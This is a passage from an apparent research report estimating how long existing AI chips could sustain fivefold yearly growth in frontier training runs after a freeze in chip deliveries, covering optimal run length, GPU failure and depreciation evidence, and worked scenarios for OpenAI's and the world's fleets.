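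The table compares this with the best run length before a freeze, using Epoch AI's updated rates for software and chips and the 2022 study's budget growth rate of 2.8-fold a year.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best length |
|---|---|
| Software, chips and budget, with all chips bought at the start | 5 months |
| Software, chips and budget, with new chips added during the run | 7 months |
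| Software and chips (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9 months |
| Software only (delivery stop) | 11 months |

The second row uses a formula that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. It assumes that a developer can add chips during a run but has to keep the software it started with. A developer with a growing budget still benefits from starting later, because most of the chips arrive near the end and it loses little by missing the early months.

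If chip deliveries stopped, the best training run would therefore be two to six months longer. Flat spending would lengthen it by less, because better chips would keep arriving.

The gain from running longer depends on how long runs already take. If GPT-6 Astra took 90 to 165 days, an 11-month run on the same chips could be 2.0 to 3.7 times as large, enough for five to ten months of fivefold annual growth. But if training times have followed Epoch AI's trend, the longest runs in late 2026 already take more than seven months. Extending those to 11 months would make them only about 1.5 times as large, enough for three months of that growth. Developers have not published the training times of their newest models, so it is hard to know which estimate is closer.

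### Objections to the calculation

The formula assumes a fixed deadline, but real developers can often delay a release. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest run to finish in any quarter will tend to be close to the best length. This makes the formula more useful for estimating how large a run could be than for predicting what a particular company will do. A company worried about losing customers might release a smaller model sooner. Uncertainty about future progress and the risk of hardware failures also favor shorter runs.

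Developers that rent chips may instead have an incentive to wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent many more chips for a short time. This works only if the run needs a small share of the chips available for rent. It would not help a developer that already needed most of the chips it could get, as many would towards the end of a freeze.

Another objection suggests that the best length for a training run is longer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with improved methods. If every software improvement worked on a partly trained model, there would be no reason to wait for better software either. Some improvements can be applied partway through, such as programs that use the chips more efficiently, but a new model design often requires starting again. The true limit is therefore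 probably somewhat longer than the formula gives.

Longer runs also leave less compute for other research. A run on 2.5 million H100e would use about a fifth of OpenAI's yearly research compute if it lasted 100 days, but 65% if it lasted 11 months. The 11-month run could be 20 to 37 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but OpenAI would have to commit the chips almost a year before it could release the model.

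The speed of software progress is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Epoch AI's interval is twofold to sixfold a year. If chip deliveries stopped, the best run length would be 17 months with twofold progress and less than 7 months with sixfold. With tenfold progress, it would fall to about five months. GPT-4.5 may already have taken that long to train, so in that case longer runs would add little or no headroom.

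## Failure, depreciation and obsolescence

If deliveries stopped, developers could not buy new chips to replace those they lost during an 11-month run. Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to more than eight, partly because people use the same word for failure, depreciation and obsolescence. Failure and obsolescence can both shrink the fleet. A chip fails when it breaks beyond repair, and becomes obsolete when it still works but its owner would rather use the space and electricity for something else. Depreciation doesn't shrink the fleet, because it happens when the owner's accountants deduct part of a chip's cost from profits, whether or not the chip still works.

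### Interruptions and replacements

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta's 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. According to Lockwood, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them for planned work such as updates. The other 419 were unplanned, nearly eight a day. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, GPU memory faults 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

At that pace, GPUs and their memory would cause about nine interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs. Meta counted the times its run stopped, not the cards it had to replace. But *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that people often repeat the figure as a failure rate of 9% a year. The data scientist David Bader gave CNN the same percentage (Duffy, *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*).

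The difference is large because the chips in a run work in sync. A fault in one can stop them all until engineers restart the run from a saved copy of the model, but the faulty GPU can often be used again soon afterwards. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, recent Nvidia GPUs can permanently replace a bad row of memory with a spare one after a reset. A GPU can do this up to 512 times.

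Interruptions during a freeze would still lower utilisation, though they would not shrink the fleet. At Meta's rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, and a run on a million would stop every three minutes. To avoid these stops, a developer would need more reliable hardware, or software that lets the other chips continue when one fails.

Replacements are much rarer. The best public count for recent chips comes from Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta using its error logs. The yearly rates below are Zeoli's. The intervals are this report's own calculations, which treat replacements as independent random events.

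| Chips | Observed for | Replaced | Yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s | 895 days | 4 | 0.36% | 0.1–0.9% |
| 608 H100s | 146 days | 2 | 0.82% | 0.1–3.0% |

Six replacements are too few to show that H100s fail more often than A100s, but the H100's memory does seem less reliable. H100s on Delta had about one uncorrectable memory error per 10 GPU-years of operation, compared with one per 32 for A100s. The H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same number of spare rows. Attempts to replace a faulty row with a spare failed eight times on the H100s in less than five months, and never on the A100s in two and a half years.

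Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those of an AI developer. Their average utilisation, as Nvidia's monitoring software measures it, was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

Repairs also take time. Cui and colleagues found that each server was unavailable for an average of 9 or 10 minutes a day. They estimated that an operator would need 5% more GPUs than its large jobs used to keep those jobs fully supplied 99.9% of the time. Unlike attrition, this reserve reduces the number of available chips only once. Setting aside 5% of a run's chips would shorten the cushion by less than two weeks at fivefold annual growth.

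### What happened to older chips

Zeoli also says that 0.4% of 27,756 V100 GPUs in Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had a double-bit error in five and a half years. In a double-bit error, two bits in the same piece of memory flip, and the GPU can detect the error but not correct it. The percentage matches the data in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024), but those data cover less than two and a half years, from January 2020 to May 2022.

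During that time, 112 of Summit's GPUs had a total of 295 double-bit errors. Oak Ridge took 11 of the 33 GPUs with more than one error out of service. It may have removed others for different reasons, so the error counts don't give a replacement rate. They do show that serious memory errors were rare and did not become more common during the period.

Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, was less reliable. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that it initially had about one failure a week, where engineers had expected one a day. Failures started to increase in July 2015. At the peak, after three and a half years in service, Titan was losing an average of 12 GPUs a day. A year at that rate without repairs would have removed 23% of its GPUs.

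The fault in the Titan supercomputer's GPUs was a manufacturing defect in the cards that held the chips, and heat and age made it worse. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links Titan's two main types of failure to bad resistors on the cards. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, half of Titan's total. Many still worked when they were replaced, because the laboratory used an Nvidia model to pick the cards most likely to fail next.

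*SSH-Net* (2026) gives a better estimate of how many failed, using a later dataset of 19,319 GPUs from Titan. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had at least one of the two main failures over almost seven years, an average of roughly 3% a year. The actual rate was far lower in 2014 and far higher in 2016. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPU problems forced Oak Ridge to carry out three rounds of repairs on the machine.

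Titan's defect was specific to one card model, and there is no reason to expect the same defect in an H100 or a Blackwell. But a few designs make up most of today's fleet, so a hidden defect in one of them could affect millions of chips at about the same age. If a third of the fleet were a single design and half of those cards had to be taken out of service, the fleet would shrink by one-sixth. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that loss would shorten the time the fleet could support larger runs by a little over a month.

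### Spare parts during a freeze

By the time Titan needed thousands of new cards, Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, and the planning for spares had assumed far fewer failures. Enough cards were eventually found or manufactured. That might be impossible after a delivery stop, but in an order stop chipmakers could still produce spare parts and would probably welcome the business.

Owners could also reuse working parts from broken servers. If 1% of GPUs fail in a year, about 8% of servers with eight GPUs will have at least one failure. Switching off all of those servers would take about 8% of the GPUs out of use, but moving their working GPUs into other servers would limit the loss to the 1% that failed. Moving GPUs is harder with designs that package the GPU and the main processor in a single module, like the H100s on Delta, because a fault in either can put both out of use.

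Owners could get more parts from servers retired for other reasons, but only for servers of the same generation. Newer designs, which provide most of the fleet's capacity, would have the fewest retired servers to take parts from.

### What nobody knows about chips after year five

The shortest estimate of a chip's life comes from an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024), the architect thought that GPUs lasted one to three years at the 60–70% utilisation common in cloud data centres. Meta's run suggests that GPUs last longer. If they lasted three years on average and failed at a steady rate, Meta would have lost about 800 of them in 54 days, but the run had only 220 interruptions from GPU faults of any kind.

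This doesn't rule out chips wearing out later, since Meta's were fairly new. Delta's A100s are better evidence because fewer than 1% needed replacing in two and a half years, though the chips were idle much of the time.

Several companies report much longer lives. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google claims to have eight-year-old TPUs working at full utilisation. Nvidia's chief financial officer has said that GPUs it shipped six years earlier were also working at full utilisation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts a GPU's life at eight years or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

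These companies sell chips or rent them out, so they have an interest in saying that chips last a long time. Most of the statements also describe only the chips that still work. Google could keep its remaining eight-year-old TPUs fully busy even if half of the originals had failed. Google has not published how many it started with or how many it replaced, and both numbers are needed to calculate the failure rate.

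Nobody can know yet how most chips in the fleet hold up after five years of use. The H100 began shipping in volume in 2023, so hardly any have been in use that long. Newer chips also use more power, and a GB200 needs over 40% more than an H100.

Heavy use probably does chips some harm. Oles and colleagues found that V100s with higher long-term use were more likely to have memory errors, and that errors followed large swings in power close to the chip's limit. Training tends to produce such swings because many chips calculate at the same time and then pause to communicate. Temperature was the main cause of trouble on Titan but made little difference on Summit, perhaps because Summit was water-cooled.

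It is reasonable to assume that about 1% of chips fail each year for the first few years, though the rate could reach several per cent a year later on. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University told CNN that AI chips would probably break down after five to ten years.

### What the accounting lives mean

A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. The table gives the periods the four largest buyers used in 2025. The figures come from theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, and *GPU Useful Life*, an online compilation, both of which summarize the companies' filings.

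| Company | Accounting life of servers | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years | Cut from 6 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | Range for equipment; theCUBE Research assumes 6 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | The norm among large cloud companies since 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 in early 2025 |

Amazon shortened its depreciation schedule for servers, saying AI was making technology change faster. At almost the same time, Meta lengthened its own schedule, which reduced its costs by $2.9 billion. The large cloud companies had settled on a six-year schedule before they bought most of their AI chips, so that figure reflects experience with ordinary servers.

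Investors care about these numbers because they affect profits. Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated.

The two sides disagree about how to spread a chip's expense over time, not about how many chips would be running. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its assumed life is four years and $5,000 a year if it is eight. In both cases, the company paid the full $40,000 at the start. Reducing the chip's book value to zero doesn't change how much arithmetic it can do.

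Depreciation could still affect the fleet indirectly. A company with lower reported profits may find it harder to borrow and so buy fewer new chips. Zeoli notes that loans secured on GPUs usually run for three to five years, and lenders might seize the chips if a company stopped repaying. But a lender would have little use for idle chips and would probably rent or sell them to someone else.

An owner deciding whether to keep a chip running should ignore its original cost, because that money is already spent. In many cases, revenue from the chip has already covered that cost. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, brought in about $50,000 net of running costs in its first two years.

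### How long chips stay at the frontier

Developers can stop using a chip for frontier training long before they retire it. Epoch AI matched its records of AI models and chips to measure the time from each commercial chip design's release to the publication of the last known model that was trained on it and was among the ten largest so far by training compute. It excluded designs used to train such a model within the past seven months, because developers might use them for another. Seven months was longer than 95% of past gaps between frontier models on the same chip.

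| Designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and later | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6–4.5 years |

The later designs are a better guide to current training because developers used each of them for an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for the older ones. Five designs are still a small sample. Epoch AI could not identify the chips used to train some models, and knowing them might have changed the result in nine cases. Developers also publish models weeks or months after training them, so the true lifespans are slightly shorter.

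A chip's lifespan in frontier training is counted from the design's release, so a developer that buys it two years later gets less use from it there. Nvidia released the Hopper generation in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. If both had the median lifespan, Hopper would leave frontier training around the end of 2026 and Blackwell around 2028.

Those dates would not be limits if deliveries stopped, because each earlier design lost its place when developers could get something better. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation about every two years. Without a successor, Blackwell chips would stay at the frontier until they failed.

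Chips still do other work after they are no longer used to train frontier models. Bader estimates that a GPU can be used for training for 18 to 24 months, then for inference for about five years. Epoch AI's results suggest a longer training period, but chips are usually used in that order, first for training and later for serving users.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a finding that complicates that order: the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Agentic inference means running models that work through long tasks in many steps. It needs a lot of fast memory and quick communication between chips, and newer chips have improved more in those areas than in arithmetic.

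If no chips were retired during the year, those more than a year old provided 38% of raw capacity at year-end (1/2.6) but only 22% of agentic inference capacity (1/4.6). A developer short of chips might therefore lose fewer customers if it moved its older chips to training and kept the newest for serving agents. The advantage would be smaller for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

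Very large models can also be awkward to run on old chips. In 8-bit form, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 25 of Delta's A100s, or 11 of its H100s. The more chips a model is spread across, the more time they spend communicating.

### When an owner switches a chip off

An owner might switch off a working chip either because it earns less than it costs to run or to free its power and space for a better chip.

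Most chips still rent for well above their running cost. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, mostly for data centre space, while the chip rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Its rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. At that pace, it would reach 40 cents in another five to seven years, when the oldest A100s would be 11 to 13 years old. The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

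Zeoli uses the same running cost for an H100. The market rent for an H100 averaged $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and it would have to fall by 83% before switching the chip off saved money.

The second reason explains more of the retirements so far. Zeoli lists when the big clouds gave up their older GPUs:

| Chip | Cloud | Approximate age at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | Google and Microsoft | 7 years |
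| V100 | Microsoft | 8 years |
| P100 | Google | 9 years |

None of them were retired because the chips had stopped working. Software support can end at a similar age. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming tools in August 2025, eight years after release.

Newer chips make better use of scarce electricity. One megawatt can power about 690 H100s, which would earn roughly $14 million a year at March's rent. The same megawatt could power about 480 GB200s, with a capacity of 1,210 H100e. At the same rent per H100e, they would earn about $25 million a year. The new chips alone would cost $16 million to $20 million, so the extra revenue would pay for them in less than two years. A company that couldn't get more electricity might scrap working H100s to free up power for newer chips.

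*GPU Useful Life* says each generation delivers three to four times the performance per watt of the last, so chips two generations old use 9 to 16 times as much energy for the same work. The GB200 delivers only 1.75 times the H100's performance per watt in 8-bit arithmetic, according to the figures above. The larger gains may hold for some kinds of inference or for lower-precision arithmetic, but they exaggerate how soon an old chip used for training would be worth replacing.

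After a delivery stop, the owner of those H100s could not buy GB200s to replace them, so it would keep the old chips running as long as they covered their costs. The same would be true in an order stop once the last deliveries had arrived. By then, buildings that were unfinished when orders stopped might provide more electricity than the available chips could use. Flat spending would weaken this reason for retiring chips but not remove it, because better chips would still arrive, though fewer than the industry had planned for.

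The first reason could become stronger in a freeze, depending on its cause. If supply stopped while demand kept growing, old chips would earn more. There were signs of this during the shortage in October 2026, when HardverFokusz.hu reported that used B200s were selling for 158% of their original price. Epoch AI had also warned earlier that year that demand for agents could outgrow the supply of computing. In a crash that began with weak demand, rents would fall, and the oldest chips would be the first to lose money.

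Even then, a developer could rent an idle chip for little more than its running cost and use it for training. The fleet would lose that capacity only if the owner sold the chip for scrap, or stripped the data centre and never put the servers back into use.

### Kedrosky's argument

Paul Kedrosky, a partner at the investment firm SK Ventures, expects idle AI infrastructure to lose its usefulness quickly. Duffy reports that Kedrosky contrasts this with the dot-com crash of 2000, which left behind optical fibre that still carries internet traffic. He argues that AI data centres will not stay useful in the same way unless their owners keep investing in new chips.

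Over ten or twenty years he is probably right. Fibre in the ground can still be used after a decade without customers, but by then most of today's chips would be broken or too inefficient to be worth running. The buildings would last, but in Epoch AI's 10 GW plan they cost less than the server racks.

His argument is weaker over the two or three years in which developers might use up their headroom. Chips become obsolete when better ones arrive, and none would arrive during a worldwide delivery stop. The argument is stronger if only some companies stop buying. A developer that bought nothing while its rivals installed two new generations of chips could still train on its old ones, but it would pay more than they did, and its customers might leave for better models.

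OpenAI's finances also depend on how long chips remain useful. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in late 2025 that the company's position at the frontier depended on whether the best chips last three, four, five or more years. If their useful life is short, OpenAI has to raise money for replacements sooner. That would make a spending crisis more likely, though the chips would keep working after it began.

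### How fast the fleet would shrink

A simple way to account for these effects is to assume that every chip leaves the fleet when it is five years old. Losses then depend only on how old the chips are when deliveries stop. The table assumes the mix of ages that steady growth of 2.5 times a year would produce. Its last column starts from the 42 million H100e projected to be running at the end of 2026.

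| Year after the stop | Age of these chips at the stop | Share of original fleet lost | Share left | H100e left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–5 years | 2% | 98% | 41 million |
| 2 | 3–4 years | 4% | 95% | 40 million |
| 3 | 2–3 years | 10% | 85% | 36 million |
| 4 | 1–2 years | 24% | 61% | 25 million |
| 5 | Under 1 year | 60% | 0% | 0 |

Using estimated sales instead of a smooth curve gives losses of about 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% and 62%.

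Fleets with other fixed lives would shrink in the same pattern, but earlier or later:

| Life of every chip | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 96% | 86% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% |
| 6 years | 99% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| 8 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

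Two years after new spending stopped, a fleet of chips that last three years would be about two-thirds the size of one whose chips last five. If training runs grow fivefold a year, that difference equals only three months of growth. Three years after the stop, the fleet with three-year chips would be gone. Chip lifetime therefore matters fairly little to whether existing chips could support larger training runs for two years, but it is decisive for whether they could do so for three.

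Five years is probably too short a lifetime to assume if deliveries stopped. The big cloud companies kept their GPUs for seven to nine years even when they could buy much better ones, and owners who couldn't replace their chips would have more reason to keep them. Chips would also go out of service gradually, not all at the same age. If 1% failed each year and there were no other losses, 95% of the fleet would remain after five years. At the misread rate of 9%, 75% would remain after three years and 62% after five.

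If spending stayed flat, retirements would matter much less because new chips would keep arriving. If chips lasted five years, the largest loss would come in the fifth year, when owners retired all the chips they had bought in the year before the freeze. That loss would be about 7% of the fleet, which would have grown through five years of further purchases.

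## How long growth could last: worked scenarios

By the end of 2026, OpenAI could have about 7 million H100e, out of roughly 42 million running worldwide. GPT-6 Astra's training run, the largest for which there is good evidence, probably took about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With these figures, the cushion formula works for any number of chips and any length of run.

The table applies this calculation to a stop in chip deliveries. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation, training runs that grow fivefold a year, and a fleet that loses 5% of its capacity a year. That loss is well above the 1% or so of chips likely to fail in their first few years. The results are this report's own calculations. For comparison, the table repeats the calculation for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, about 16 million were in operation worldwide, and Grok 4's training run was the largest.

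| Chips on one run | Run length | Headroom, end of 2025 | Cushion, end of 2025 | Headroom, end of 2026 | Cushion, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's | 3 months | 4 | 10 months | 7 | 1.2 years |
| All of OpenAI's | 6 months | 16 | 1.7 years | 30 | 2.0 years |
| A third of the world's | 6 months | 50 | 2.4 years | 60 | 2.5 years |
| All of the world's | 1 year | 300 | 3.4 years | 360 | 3.5 years |

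A year of record chip purchases extended how long existing chips could support growing training runs by only about four months for OpenAI and about one month for the world. OpenAI's chip stock quadrupled while the largest run roughly doubled, so its stock relative to that run nearly doubled. The world's chip stock grew only slightly faster than the largest run.

The last row is an upper limit that nobody could reach, because every chip owner in the world would have to give up its chips for a year. A run using a third of the world's chips would need twice as many as OpenAI has, so it would probably need the backing of a government or an alliance of large companies.

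At the other extreme, a developer that could not connect distant sites would have a cushion of only 11 months, even if it used all of Colossus 2 for six months. This assumes the site has 1.1 million H100e, the figure in Epoch AI's database of data centres. Epoch AI's trends dashboard gives 1.5 million, which would add about two months.

### All of OpenAI's chips for six months, line by line

| Step | Calculation | Result |
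|---|---|---|
| Chips | OpenAI's projected fleet | 7 million H100e |
| Peak 16-bit speed of one H100e | 1,979 trillion ÷ 2 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second |
| Peak speed of all the chips | 7 million × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP a second |
| Actual speed | × 30% utilisation | 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP a second |
| Largest possible run | × 15.8 million seconds | 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Headroom | ÷ 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 30 |
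| Yearly loss of headroom | ln 5 − ln 0.95 | 1.66 |
| Cushion | ln 30 ÷ 1.66 | 2.0 years |

In December 2025, Lee expected that Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site could complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, that comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months. If Microsoft finished the site and filled it with chips on that schedule, the site could supply most of the compute for this run by itself.

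At first, OpenAI would need to devote only part of its chip fleet to a training run. The next table shows how much of the fleet a six-month run would need as runs grew and old chips went out of service.

| Time after deliveries stop | Run size (GPT-6 Astra = 1) | Share of OpenAI's remaining chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 1 year | 5 | 18% |
| 18 months | 11 | 41% |
| 2 years | 25 | 93% |

The first year would cause little disruption. OpenAI has given larger shares of its chips to single runs before, including GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the disruption would come in the last six months, when the run would take over the chips that serve users. Losing those chips would be especially disruptive if demand stayed as strong as it was in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's paying customers were already running into usage limits and outages that April because the company had too little server capacity,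 according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

If OpenAI kept half of its chips for users throughout, growth could last 1.6 years instead of 2.0. The shorter figure seems more realistic, because OpenAI would keep its business by giving up five months of growth.

### Milder freezes and slower growth

The cushion would be longer if spending stayed flat or if orders stopped, in which case the last deliveries would multiply the fleet by 1.8 to 2.6. The table gives the cushion in years for the same run, which uses all of OpenAI's chips for six months. It assumes that OpenAI keeps its share of the world's fleet.

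| Yearly growth of runs | Delivery stop | Order stop | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.0 | 2.4–2.6 | 3.0 |
| 3× | 3.0 | 3.5–3.8 | 5.1 |
| 2.3× | 3.8 | 4.5–4.9 | 7.8 |

If spending stayed flat, growth could last three years. Growing fivefold a year, the training run would by then be 125 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI would have 4.2 times as many H100e as at the start, after losses of 5% a year. Multiplying its original headroom of 30 by 4.2 gives about 125, so the run could grow no further.

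Based on the end-2025 figures, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for about two and a half years if spending stays flat, or threefold a year for 2.4 years if chip deliveries stop.

The bottom row uses the pace of OpenAI's training runs between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its last figure is somewhat doubtful, because it assumes chips keep getting 37% more cost-effective every year for almost eight years in an industry that has stopped growing. OpenAI might also lose some of its share of the fleet to richer companies such as Google and Meta.

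### Which uncertainties matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The starting point is again a delivery stop, with all of OpenAI's chips on a six-month run and a cushion of 2.0 years.

| Assumption | Main value | Worse for growth | Better for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of runs | 5× | 6×: 1.8 years | 2.3×: 3.8 years |
| Starting run, in FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁷: 1.1 years | 5 × 10²⁶: 2.5 years |
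| Share of OpenAI's chips | All | A fifth: 1.1 years | – |
| Run length | 6 months | 3 months: 1.6 years | 11 months: 2.4 years |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20%: 1.8 years | 50%: 2.4 years |
| Number format | 16-bit | – | 8-bit: 2.5 years |
| OpenAI's chips | 7 million | 5.2 million: 1.9 years | – |
| Yearly attrition | 5% | 30%: 1.7 years | 1%: 2.1 years |

Attrition has little effect on how long training runs could keep growing, though it gets a lot of attention in arguments about an AI bubble. Losing 30% of the chips every year would end the growth only four months sooner.

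Utilisation and number format matter less than the table suggests, because both also affect the estimate of the starting run. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained GPT-6 Astra in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. If it used 8-bit, the run was up to twice as large in FLOP, but a future run could use the same format and would be larger by the same factor. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to compare chip time. GPT-6 Astra used between 62,000 and 115,000 H100e-years, and OpenAI's whole fleet provides 3.5 million in six months. That gives a headroom of 30 to 56 times and a cushion of 2.0 to 2.4 years, whatever the format.

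A developer would gain from switching to a smaller number format only if its training runs still used 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes the major developers already train widely in 8-bit formats, and it sees little or no room to shrink formats below the 8 or 4 bits now common. Switching would extend growth once, by a few months at best.

The growth rate affects the result most, followed by the size of the starting run, and the two are connected. Suppose the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4. Some developer would then have trained a model with about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 without revealing it. OpenAI would have only sixfold headroom over that run, enough for 1.1 years of growth at the same pace. If GPT-6 Astra's run is instead the largest, growth has already slowed to about 2.3-fold a year, and the 30-fold headroom would last 3.8 years at that rate.

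The two readings of the evidence for 2026 therefore lead to estimates almost three years apart, a far larger difference than any plausible error in the number of chips would cause. The second reading fits the public record better, but developers reveal so little about training compute that the first remains possible.

Developers might not want fivefold growth. According to Transformer, GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing when it came out. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication he believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A company with that experience might prefer to use its chips for more experiments. Training runs would then grow less, so the fleet would support their growth for longer.

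### When the age of the chips begins to matter

A constant loss of 5% a year keeps the formula simple, but a fleet of mostly new chips may lose few at first and many later. The table uses fixed chip lifetimes instead, again for the case where deliveries stop and a training run can use all of OpenAI's chips. It assumes that OpenAI's chips have the same mix of ages as AI chips worldwide.

| How chips leave the fleet | Cushion at 5× growth | At 3× | At 2.3× |
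|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.8 years |
| All at 3 years old | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 2.6 years |
| All at 5 years old | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |
| All at 8 years old | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.0 years |

For the first three years, assuming that chips last five years gives almost the same result as assuming a constant 5% annual loss. After three years, the constant loss would leave 86% of the fleet and the five-year schedule would leave 85%. After four years, the figures are 81% and 61%, and after five they are 77% and zero.

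Chip lifetime therefore matters mainly when runs grow slowly. At fivefold growth, a developer would use up its headroom before many chips were old enough to retire. At 2.3-fold growth, the growth would end more than a year early if chips lasted only three years.

### Epoch AI's estimate of one to two years

The closest published estimate to these results is from Edelman and Ho, who wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in September 2025 that training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years. That range includes the 1.7 years in the first table for all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because Edelman and Ho were not considering a stop in chip deliveries.

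They estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year and argued that such growth would slow as projects got bigger. If a developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year and its training runs grow fivefold, the share of its compute that each run needs grows 2.3-fold a year. Over one to two years, that share would rise by a factor of 2.3 to 5.2. The newsletter gives no calculation for its range, but a run using half of OpenAI's chips for three months would fit it. Such a run had a headroom of 4 at the end of 2025, which would last 1.7 years if the company's compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year.

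They argue that growth will slow because investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, given the enormous cost and uncertain returns of a much larger data centre. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. The pace of expansion therefore depends on the lead time from planning a model to releasing it.

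Larger expansions of compute have longer lead times. A developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of compute almost immediately. A very large data centre or power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years, and the chip factories needed for a $300 billion expansion take four to five. Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Their adjustment for this delays a developer's trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, on the simple trend, to about 2035.

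They acknowledged weak points in the argument. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes a year or two. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it is released.

Over the following year, compute growth did not slow in the way they expected. OpenAI's spending roughly tripled again in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in 2023. The largest single site had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, and has about 1.1 million now.

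Lead times have been about as long as the newsletter said. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Contrary to the newsletter, investors did not wait for results from one expansion before funding the next. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion in debt for it, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. The money pays for data centres at five sites, where several developers can build at the same time, so a larger programme did not have to take longer to build.

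Investors in the same deals also showed some of the caution that Edelman and Ho described. They committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's Google chips, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Investors wanted 8.5% interest on the part without that protection, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. They also release the money in about 16 stages, as the equipment arrives. If Broadcom or Google became unwilling to carry such risks, the next programme might have to wait for revenue.

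Edelman and Ho also expected training runs to take a larger share of each developer's chips, but OpenAI's largest publicly known runs have taken a smaller share. Developers could therefore still make that reallocation, and they now have several times as many chips to draw on.

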